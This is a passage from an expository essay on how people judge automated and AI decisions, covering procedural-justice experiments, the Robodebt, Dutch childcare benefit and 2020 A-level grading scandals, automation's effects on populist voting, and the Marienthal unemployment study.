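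A hearing seems to backfire when people have reason to think that nobody was really listening. They have more reason to think so when they are refused repeatedly, or when others agree with them, because it is harder for someone to believe that she misjudged her own case when her neighbours say the same. The psychologist Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that people are also likely to regard a hearing as a sham if whoever grants it profits from the decision, as an employer does when it sets wages. Lind and Tyler thought that this frustration effect was uncommon. It was in laboratories, but participants there usually met an apparently neutral experimenter once and had no one to compare their experiences with.

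Automated appeals could easily meet all three conditions. Suppose the bank invites the plumber to explain her circumstances in a box on its website, then sends the same refusal ten seconds later. She tries again with more detail, gets the same wording, and then finds a forum where hundreds of people have received the same letter. She probably feels less heard than a borrower in 1975 would have, even though she has had more chances to explain herself.

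People may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they can see what others with different experiences had to say. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue, and a display shows many participants' experiences alongside the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, those who explored the display thought the process was more legitimate, trusted it more, and better understood other people's perspectives. But the participants had nothing to lose from the decisions, and the display let them hear from other citizens, whereas a bank's appeals page does not.

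### How people judge decisions by AI systems

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early test of whether people would accept AI systems making political decisions. In April 2019 they asked 572 members of a German online panel, which was not representative of the country, to read about one of three ways to divide the EU's annual budget. In one version EU politicians decided, in another an AI system decided, and in the third politicians approved the AI system's proposals. Participants rated their version on five-point scales for input, throughput and output legitimacy.

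Participants rated the AI system acting alone about half a point lower than the politicians on input legitimacy and a third of a point lower on throughput legitimacy. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI system to score higher on results, but participants thought it slightly less likely than the politicians to achieve the budget's goals (3.15 against 3.37). When politicians kept the final decision, the only detectable drop was about a quarter of a point on input legitimacy. The politicians themselves scored only 1.90 on input legitimacy, so people preferred them to the AI system without believing that they listened.

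*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports similar results from a follow-up experiment, which surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about where to build wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and a public authority approved them. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, again on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Telling people that energy supply was a matter of national security made no detectable difference either.

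The gap is surprisingly small, since the alternative was a council in which citizens could discuss the plans, while the AI system only took account of data about local opinion. The experiment had no version in which the AI system decided alone, and Lünich and colleagues stress that they compared two whole procedures and did not isolate the effect of AI. The participants also answered before chatbots became common, so many were judging a technology they had hardly used.

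People seem to want a human to make the final decision in court too, but they are not very demanding about what the human does. In the two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia), people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave reasons that people could follow. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, with 7,651 participants, on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Having a human review the AI system's recommendation and keep the final say closed the gap overall, even when the human barely examined the case. The gap closed completely for white and conservative participants, but only partly for some others.

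If a nominal review is enough to make people feel that a procedure is fair, a court that wants to use AI has little reason to pay for a thorough one, which is worse for defendants. The branch manager who cannot understand or overrule the score might likewise reassure customers just by being there, though the reassurance may not last once a customer asks her to change something.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, returned to the question of whether people value procedure for its results or for the respect it shows them. Each of 1,919 American job seekers chose between two hypothetical hiring systems eight times. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human evaluation from the start or an independent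 check for bias.

Having a human make the decision raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system by 27 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised it by 28.5. The option to appeal to a human raised it by 16 points, the option of a human evaluation from the start by 13, an explanation by 13, and a bias check by 7.

Job seekers valued an appeal, a human evaluation and a bias check about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Lind and Tyler would predict this result, which suggests that an employer cannot fully make up for removing appeals by improving its software.

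Other explanations are less flattering. Wang and colleagues note that applicants may doubt that appeals work when a system makes many errors, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated. Survey respondents may also see an appeal as a good thing without working out how often they would need it. In support of this, applicants only slightly preferred a system in which a human decided every case to one in which AI rejected some applicants first, even though no human would ever see those rejected applications. As in the court experiments, people seemed to value the presence of a human more than what the human could do for them.

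Some evidence suggests that people care less about who decides than these experiments imply. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers and assigned each to a human manager or an "AI boss". A survey weeks later found that working for the AI boss had made little difference to the workers' views on AI in government, while factual information about the technology had changed them noticeably. However, a worker with an unwelcome assignment lost little, whereas a claimant who loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent.

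People's standards for human decision-makers can also change. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. Participants who first thought about AI making decisions became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about AI. A human hearing may therefore appeal less to people who remember officials treating them badly.

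People can also use a system without accepting it. Most job applicants need a job more than they need a fair procedure. The job seekers in the hiring experiment rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on a five-point scale, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24.

### The case for good results without taking part

Many political scientists doubt that citizens want much of a say. The best-known argument for this view is John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's *Stealth Democracy* (2002), which used a national survey and discussion groups to ask Americans how they wanted their government to work. Most disliked political argument, thought that compromise meant selling out and did not want to spend more time on politics. Almost a third agreed that government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions, and a similar share said the same of successful business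 people.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued that people ask for more influence mainly because they think politicians are self-interested, and that they actually want capable people with nothing to gain to make decisions for them. They called this "stealth" democracy because, like a stealth aircraft, it would exist without people noticing it. Citizens would know that they could hold their rulers accountable but would hardly ever do so.

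An AI system might suit such citizens well. It does not take bribes or run for re-election, and if it processes a tax refund correctly in two days, few people will ask how. In a 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change, a Spanish research institute, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. On this view, the low input scores in the budget experiment matter little, because most of the people who correctly said they had no influence would not have used it.

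*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Engel, Luigi Mittone and colleagues that supports this view more directly, because it measured what people would pay for a say. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 percent of it as tax. By default, the tax went to one of ten organisations chosen at random, but participants could pay to have a vote decide instead. Depending on the form of vote, the most popular organisation got all the money, the top three shared it, or every organisation got a share in proportion to its votes.

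The more influence a rule gave people, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. When asked which organisations they expected to be popular, most participants correctly predicted that others would vote for ones they could accept themselves. They were paying for a say because it would send the money where they wanted it to go. Engel concludes that people sought input legitimacy (a say in the decision) as a means of getting output legitimacy (a result they accept).

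The experiment shows that people can want a say for practical reasons, as Thibaut and Walker would have expected. It was not designed to test whether people also mind how others treat them, since no official ignored participants or accused them of cheating. Engel himself writes that the most important source of compliance with the law is how people feel officials and courts have treated them or those close to them.

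Michael Neblo and colleagues challenged the idea that people dislike taking part in politics. *Who Wants to Deliberate, and Why?* (2010) found that many Americans would welcome a chance to discuss policy with their representatives. Those most interested often took little part in party politics, perhaps because they disliked the politics on offer more than politics itself.

Even if Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right about most people most of the time, the citizens they describe still expect to be able to object when something goes wrong. A person can ignore the benefits office for years because she assumes that somebody there would correct a serious mistake. Large numbers of people in Australia, the Netherlands and England have had that assumption tested.

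### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records. The agency's figures covered each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

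Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and claimed benefits for the other six months, when she had no income. The software would average her earnings over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have lied about her income whenever she claimed benefits, and to owe money back. By law, her entitlement depended on what she had actually earned in each fortnight, so the average could not show that she had been overpaid.

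Officials had used averaging before, but less often, and they usually checked with employers. Under Robodebt the agency sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had previously handled in a year, and left recipients to disprove the debts. Some had to find payslips from five or more years earlier.

Recipients could ask the agency for a review and then go to a tribunal, but as with the plumber's loan, winning a case might not change the rule. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The agency did not appeal or change the scheme, and other recipients did not learn of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

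When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Many had paid, often out of fear or because they assumed the government must be right. Others shared their stories through a campaign called #NotMyDebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that a minister had abused his power by using recipients' personal information in the media to discourage criticism.

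Legal challenges ended Robodebt. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases to the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public and binding. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone that November, shortly before it conceded one of the cases, and in 2020 it promised refunds. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

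Parents in the Netherlands receive a childcare allowance in advance, and the tax office checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that the officials received no explanation for a high score.

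The model helped decide which parents officials examined, but the officials' later decisions caused the worst harm. The tax office demanded the whole year's allowance back for small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom officials labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders could not repay in affordable instalments. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare agency, before checking each family.

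Parents could formally object to the tax office, go to court and finally appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. But the tax office took a long time to answer, lost or withheld documents and gave some parents files with pages blacked out. Until October 2019 the Council of State accepted that the law required full repayment, so even parents who got a proper hearing usually lost. These parents met all the conditions for the frustration effect, since they kept explaining themselves to an office that stood to recover money from them, and many knew others in the same position. However, no one measured their sense of injustice at each stage, so the resemblance to Folger's experiments is only suggestive.

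Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. Some complained, found lawyers and took their cases to the National Ombudsman, whose 2017 report urged the tax office to compensate one group of parents. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the matter for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and resigned in January 2021. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later. At the time, an estimated 26,000 parents were affected, and tens of thousands more later asked for compensation.

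### England's A-level grades

English students apply to university with their grades in exams called A-levels. When the government cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, it asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades roughly the same as in earlier years. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. Ofqual then used a statistical model that largely replaced the predictions with grades based on each school's past results, and assigned those grades to students according to their rank.

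A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than her work deserved. The model relied more on teachers' predictions in very small classes, where past results were a poor guide. Teachers tended to predict generously, and private schools had more small classes, so these schools gained.

Schools could appeal if they thought Ofqual had used the wrong data or that past results were a misleading guide to that year's students. Students could not appeal directly or challenge their teachers' ranking. They could sit an exam in the autumn, after their university course had started.

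On 13 August students learned that about 39 percent of grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Many lost university places that day. They protested outside the Department for Education, went on television, wrote to members of parliament and threatened legal action. On 17 August the government gave in and let students have their teachers' grade if it was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38 percent.

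*Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?* (Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols, 2024) examined seven cases, including the grades, Tesla's first fatal Autopilot crash and a facial recognition company's use of people's photographs. It analysed news articles and more than 184,000 Facebook and Reddit posts and comments, and concluded that people mostly objected to a lack of transparency, consent and influence, and less often to the technology. Only 525 of the posts concerned Ofqual, so the study is better evidence about reactions to AI in general than about the students.

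### Why students won in days and claimants waited years

All the students learned their results on the same morning. Each could compare her grade with her teachers' prediction, and within hours anyone could see that thousands of others had the same complaint. Benefit claimants, by contrast, received letters one at a time over several years. Each letter accused its recipient of a specific mistake, so she could reasonably assume that she had got something wrong, and many were too ashamed to mention it.

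Politicians and newspapers had also spent years describing benefit claimants as possible cheats, while nobody suspected the students of fraud. Schools, universities and parents could speak for the students, and some of those parents voted for the governing party. Claimants had help from charities and a few lawyers, but looking for payslips left them less time to object.

The students' deadline also helped them. Universities were filling places that week, so sending the matter to a review would in effect have decided it, whereas a dispute over a debt from 2012 could be put off. Scotland had abandoned a similar grading system on 11 August, so English ministers had to explain why their students deserved less.

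Giving the students what they wanted was also much cheaper. Ofqual already had the teachers' predictions, and most of the cost fell on universities that had to find more places. Stopping Robodebt meant giving up expected savings and repaying hundreds of millions of dollars. The Dutch tax office would have had to reopen years of cases and admit that it had ruined innocent families.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the official appeals procedures explain little of the result. The parents had the most elaborate appeals system and waited the longest, while the students had almost none and won in four days. Reviewing appeals one case at a time can even protect a bad rule, because the institution can settle the cases it would lose and keep applying the rule in the rest.

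### How much of the blame belongs to the software

Very little of this was artificial intelligence in the current sense. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and Ofqual used a publicly described statistical model. Only the Dutch system learned from data, and even there, a repayment rule written by people caused most of the harm.

Officials in Australia and the Netherlands had also been warned. In late 2014, lawyers in Australia's social services department advised that income averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet stated that no change was needed. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the Dutch tax office, advised her managers that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. Ofqual's model did much to prevent grade inflation, as ministers had asked.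 The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the model in 2021 and concluded that any statistical method of awarding grades would have struggled to win public confidence in those circumstances.

The software still made a difference. It let the Australian agency accuse far more people than its staff could have investigated, and it removed the review by officials who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. In the Netherlands, it gave officials grounds for suspicion but no way to examine those grounds. A more capable AI system might have asked the student for her payslips, or written her a more persuasive letter about the debt.

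Automation also gave those in charge something else to blame. Nine days after his government reversed the A-level results, British Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

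## How relative loss and blame turn powerlessness into resentment

When Johnson blamed an algorithm for the A-level results, he gave pupils something other than his ministers to be angry with. They were angry because they thought they deserved the grades their teachers had predicted, and knew that somebody had chosen to give them lower ones. People can be powerless without believing that they deserve better or that anyone is to blame.

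### Comparison and desert

Relative deprivation is a person's resentful judgement that they or their group have less than they deserve. The American sociologist Samuel Stouffer coined the term in 1949 to explain a puzzle in wartime surveys of soldiers. Men in the Army Air Corps were promoted much faster than military policemen but were more frustrated about promotion. Stouffer argued that airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted.

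In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), the British sociologist W. G. Runciman defines a person as relatively deprived of something if she lacks it, sees that others have it (or remembers having it herself), wants it, and thinks it feasible for her to have it. The last condition suggests that powerlessness does not always lead to resentment, because someone who is convinced that things could never be different may not feel deprived at all.

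Runciman also separated personal from group deprivation. The plumber feels personal deprivation if she thinks the bank lends to other plumbers whose accounts are no better than hers. She feels group deprivation if she thinks its software treats self-employed people worse than employees. Personal deprivation should lead people to try to improve their own position, by working harder or cheating, while group deprivation should lead them to protest or turn against another group.

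In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the American political scientist Ted Gurr used relative deprivation to explain political violence. He described it as a gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. The gap can widen when conditions get worse, when hopes rise while conditions stay the same, or when a long improvement suddenly stops. Robert Folger, the psychologist who had studied how a hearing can backfire, later added a role for procedure. He argued that people resent a bad result when they can imagine a better one and a fairer process that would have produced it, and do not expect things to improve soon.

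Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, combined 210 studies with 186,073 participants to find out how much relative deprivation predicts. They started with more than 860 studies, but many had never asked people whether they felt deprived. Gurr, for example, had inferred people's feelings from national figures on trade, growth and the cost of living.

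Across all tests, relative deprivation had an average correlation of only 0.13 with outcomes such as protest, prejudice, theft and ill health, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences between people in those outcomes. The average correlation rose to 0.23 when researchers used good measures, asked whether the gap felt unfair, and matched group deprivation with group outcomes and personal deprivation with personal ones. In the nine projects that asked directly about anger or resentment, it was 0.34, which accounts for about 12 percent of the differences.

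Those figures support the view that a gap matters mainly when people resent it. But for collective action, questions about feelings predicted no better (0.14) than questions about the size of the gap (0.15). Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so some participants may have felt deprived because they had joined a protest. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies also ask whom people hold responsible and whether they feel powerful enough to act. A later analysis, *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation* (2018), covered 31 countries and found stronger effects in individualistic ones, so the same loss may provoke less resentment in some societies than in others.

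### A richer town with unhappy clerks

Suppose the bank clerk lives in a town of 100 households. Forty belong to clerks, who have $50,000 a year each, 40 to tradespeople, who have $40,000, and 20 to business owners and engineers, who have $100,000. Ten years later, AI has made the town much richer. After inflation, the clerks have $52,000, the tradespeople $60,000 and the owners and engineers $250,000.

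Every household has gained, but the clerks' share of the town's income has fallen from 36 to 22 percent. They have dropped from second place to last, behind the plumber whose loan application one of them used to type in. They may also lose materially, because the average household income has risen from $56,000 to about $95,000 and the price of a house near the good school has probably risen with it.

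Whether the clerks resent this depends on what they compare their situation with and how they explain it. A clerk who compares it with her situation ten years ago may feel content. One who compares herself with the plumber may decide that plumbers had been underpaid and have earned their rise. If she then learns that the bank built its system from records of her past decisions, she may feel that the owners' gains are partly hers. She still has to decide who wronged her, which could be the bank's directors, the software company, the government or the overseas call centre. If she blames herself for not retraining, she will probably feel ashamed and keep quiet about it.

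*Who is left behind?* studies support for the populist radical right, parties that combine hostility to immigration with attacks on established elites. It uses a household's position in the income ranking to separate loss of status from worsening finances, and concludes that status loss is the economic source of these parties' support.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

Most studies of how automation affects votes concern factory robots, which displaced workers long before chatbots existed. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency in 2016. They compared that year's results in 3,108 counties with those from 2012 and estimated how much each area's exposure to robots had grown between 2011 and 2015.

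Their robot counts were national, so they weighted each industry's growth in robots by its share of local jobs. If a tenth of an area's workers built cars, and car plants nationwide added ten robots per thousand workers, the car industry added one unit to the area's exposure.

Areas with many robots also differ from others in ways that could affect the vote. Frey and colleagues therefore controlled for education, race, age, unemployment, dependence on manufacturing and competition from Chinese imports, and compared counties within the same state. They also used an instrumental variable, which should affect the vote only through its effect on robots. It was based on each area's mix of industries in 1980, which recent local troubles could not have changed. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in ten European countries, was too weak to be informative once they added all the controls.

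In their preferred estimate, each unit of exposure raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points. Exposure rose by 0.82 units on average, so robots would account for about 1.1 points of an average Republican gain of 5.9 points per county, or a little under a fifth. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives an effect less than half as large.

Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure to robots had hardly grown, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the election. But fewer than 78,000 votes decided those three states, so almost anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have changed the result. With the smaller estimate, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton, and Trump would still have won. County results also cannot show whether the people who lost out to robots were the ones who changed their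 votes.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided that last problem by studying individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Classifying voters by their current jobs, the simplest method, would have made a man who lost his place on an assembly line and now serves coffee seem safe from robots.

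Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs a person with a given background would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in each country and year. Their earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument to keep domestic events from distorting the result.

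Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, reports that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose the radical right than voters at the 25th, when average support was around 5 percent. The World's *The Italian job* (2022) reports a smaller effect from the same research, 2.8 points on a base of 4.8 percent, presumably for a different change in exposure. It adds that the shift to the left was only a third as strong. These effects are large for small parties, but they compare more and less exposed voters and do not measure what share of the radical right's votes was due to robots.

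Exposed voters also thought worse of the economy, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. Their votes show that people can feel powerless and still support radical change, perhaps because voting takes so little effort.

The effect of robots on votes remained when Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism and for the sense that one's status is under threat. If robots changed votes only by making people fear for their status, controlling for that fear should have removed the effect. Either surveys measure status badly, or money and job security also affect votes directly.

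### Fear of decline among people who still have jobs

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) tested the importance of status by following the same workers over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. He studied people in routine jobs, who make up about 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies. These jobs tend to disappear slowly, as older workers retire and employers hire fewer replacements, so many people keep their jobs while the occupation shrinks.

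Kurer compared workers who stayed in routine jobs with those who left by various paths, including unemployment. The groups differed in many ways before anyone left, so he used marginal structural models, which make them more comparable by giving more weight to workers whose path was unlikely given their history.

Kurer found that perceived decline in the social hierarchy, rather than unemployment or acute hardship, drove support for right-wing populist parties. He argues that workers who stay in a shrinking occupation are drawn to nostalgic and socially conservative politics, while those who lose their jobs make economic demands. An earlier version of his paper reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether they ended up better or worse off. His comparison explains which workers moved right, but not how much of the populist vote automation produced.

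A study of 11 countries by Zhen Jie Im and colleagues found that the radical right's gains among workers at risk of automation came largely from mainstream right-wing parties, according to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work.

Automation is also unlikely to be the main reason for these parties' rise. *Decomposing the Rise of the Populist Radical Right* (Danieli, Gidron and colleagues, 2024) found that changes in voters' opinions, voters' demographics and the parties' positions explained little of it between 2005 and 2020. The main change was that voters came to care more about cultural issues and less about economic ones. Automation may have contributed to that shift, but so may immigration, the financial crisis and many other things.

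### Blaming trade and immigration

Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) suggests that people often blame foreigners for losses that technology helped to cause. Using a national survey from the 2016 American election, Wu found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after she accounted for the usual explanations of these views.

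This mistake is easy to make. A factory may close because a rival with robots can undercut it. Its workers see the closure and the foreign goods in the shops, but they may never see the robots. Radical-right parties then offer them an explanation. Anelli and colleagues, quoted in The World, observe that these parties combine the idea of "taking back control" with the defence of a traditional way of life.

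But Wu inferred blame from people's views on policy, and trade did cost many Americans their jobs, so some of those who resented it were right. In a poll that asked people directly, about as many blamed technology as offshoring. Frey and colleagues cite this 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work, in which 35 percent gave technology replacing jobs as a reason and 32 percent gave jobs going overseas. They also cite a 2017 survey in which 58 percent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines.

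Many workers may therefore have understood what technology was doing to them but had no way to vote on it. In 2016 they could vote for tariffs and a border wall, but neither main candidate proposed limits on robots. Piero Stanig, one of the researchers behind the European study, suggests in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that workers turned to the right partly because labour unions had declined. A strong union can tell its members who is responsible for their losses and what to demand.

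### Whether AI companies are easier to blame

A translator who loses work to AI can name several AI companies and has probably used their products, whereas few car workers could have named the company that built the robots on their line. Some leaders of AI companies have predicted the job losses themselves. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The companies are also becoming physically visible. *AI backlash* (Lim, 2026) describes how the chief executives of Oracle and OpenAI joined Michigan's governor in June 2026 to break ground on a data centre, which drew protesters the following month.

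In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, more than half of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But people can distrust a company without blaming it for a lost job, and researchers have hardly studied whether workers blame these companies when they lose work. A translator might instead blame the agency that stopped calling, cheaper translators abroad, or herself.

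The history of robots gives some reason to doubt that AI companies will get most of the blame. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) review the research in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* and find no systematic backlash against machines, including AI. They cite work by Shir Raviv showing that after ChatGPT appeared, politicians and other elites seldom talked about it in terms of unemployment. But the pessimists in the survey on AI and political backlash wanted the government to tax and regulate AI, so they had connected the harm with the technology.

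Studies disagree about the direction of AI's effect on votes. Antoniades and colleagues studied American counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and measured AI adoption as the ratio of AI-related job vacancies to unemployed people. They used a shift-share design, which combines a national change (here the arrival of ChatGPT) with each county's existing mix of occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. They attribute this partly to moderates who rewarded the party in power for a good local economy and partly to educated, left-leaning workers who moved in for the jobs.

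This is an unusually large response to a small change, since one standard deviation was an increase of only about 0.1 percent in the share of AI vacancies. Counties that attract AI jobs may also have been changing in other ways, though the result held when the researchers controlled for robots, imports and the pandemic. They studied places where AI was creating jobs, so their findings are weak evidence of how people vote when AI replaces them.

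In western Europe, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. It argues that these workers expect AI to raise their pay. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used a different measure of exposure across 26 European countries and found that exposed workers were more likely to support the radical right.

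The second study used surveys from roughly 2016 to 2022, so nearly all respondents answered before ChatGPT's release. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do or assist with much of the work, whether or not anyone in it has used AI. Exposed workers can therefore include both a lawyer who expects to handle more cases and a clerk who expects to lose her job. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, surveyed British people about both the risks and the opportunities they expected, because the two may affect political attitudes differently.

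### The missing white-collar jobs

By late 2026, office workers in the United States seemed to be losing ground. In *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), Axios reported an estimate by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report named AI as a possible cause.

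The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before the pandemic. Many companies hired too many people in 2021 and then faced sharply higher interest rates. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. AI may well explain more of the later losses than the early ones, but the single total combines the two.

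Other evidence on jobs is mixed. The Kiel Institute's *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026) classes software developers, data analysts and translators among the most exposed workers, but its baseline estimates show no detectable effect of exposure.

If AI explains many of the missing jobs, Kurer's account suggests that people who still have jobs may be the most resentful. Like the routine workers in his account, they see colleagues leave without being replaced, and their own standing becomes less certain each year. Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration, told Selcuk Gultasli in an interview that AI could bring highly skilled workers into populist movements that had relied on manual workers. This is a prediction, and educated workers may well choose different parties. Antoniades and colleagues cite research by Gaetano Inglese suggesting that young people's views, if anything, move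 left in response to AI. Brookings found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, largely because of where the exposed occupations are concentrated.

Office workers also differ in what they want from work. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, grouped workers by whether they valued a job mainly for money or for other reasons, such as interest or community. These groups differed more in their political reactions to the threat of AI among high-income and white-collar workers than among manual and service workers. For example, an accountant who works mainly for the salary may have a different political reaction to the same AI software than one who loves accounting.

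The graduates whom nobody hired, by contrast, have no closed factory to blame and no former workmates to talk to. Like the benefit claimants in Australia, they receive their bad news in separate letters, and each can reasonably conclude that she interviewed badly. In Runciman's terms, any deprivation she feels is personal, so she is more likely to apply for another course than to join a protest. A widely reported figure of 1.5 million missing jobs could change that by showing her how many others are in the same position, even if it doesn't show how many of those jobs AI took.

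## Withdrawal and quiet resistance

People have long asked whether those in the graduates' position eventually rebel. Around 1930, Austrian socialists argued over whether long unemployment would make workers revolutionary or apathetic. According to the historian Nathan Marcus, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested settling this by studying Marienthal, a small place south of Vienna whose only factory had closed.

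One reason to expect apathy is that people can give up without any of the things they need to rebel: a grievance, someone to blame, some hope of success and others who will join them.

### A village without work

Marienthal's textile workers did not become revolutionaries after their factory closed in 1929, although they had a strong socialist tradition, had gone on strike in the early 1920s, and now had plenty of time for politics. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported that only about 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants had work after the closure.

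Ten psychologists worked in Marienthal from late 1931. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel write in *Marienthal* (1933) that the team avoided being mere observers by handing out clothes, running a sewing class and offering medical advice. While doing this, they wrote down what they saw and heard. They also visited about a hundred families, collected library and club records, and asked people to record on a sheet how they spent each hour of the day.

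People had more time to read but read less. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democrats' main newspaper lost 60 percent of its local subscribers between 1927 and 1930, even though the unemployed could buy it very cheaply. A lighter paper with the same politics cost more than twice as much and lost only 27 percent of its subscribers, so people were not simply saving money.

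Political groups had cut their fees to almost nothing for the unemployed, but between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the German nationalist athletic club lost half. The cycling club, which helped with insurance, kept all of its members, and the cremation society, which spared families the cost of a funeral, grew by 19 percent. Party fights became rarer, but more people secretly reported their neighbours for working while on benefits. The authorities received 9 such reports in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, and nearly all of the increase came from false reports.

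The men also lost track of time. Watching from a window, the researchers saw that two-thirds of the men walking down the main street stopped at least twice. One man could account for almost none of his morning and wrote on his time sheet, "In the meantime midday comes around." The women still had homes to run and kept to a timetable, though many said they missed the factory, and not only for the wages.

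Jahoda and her colleagues estimated that 70 percent of families were resigned, meaning they kept their homes and children in order but had no plans and wanted very little. Another 23 percent were "unbroken" and still had hopes, and 7 percent had collapsed into despair or neglect. Children had lowered their expectations too, and the Christmas presents they wished for cost a third as much as those wished for by children in nearby villages.

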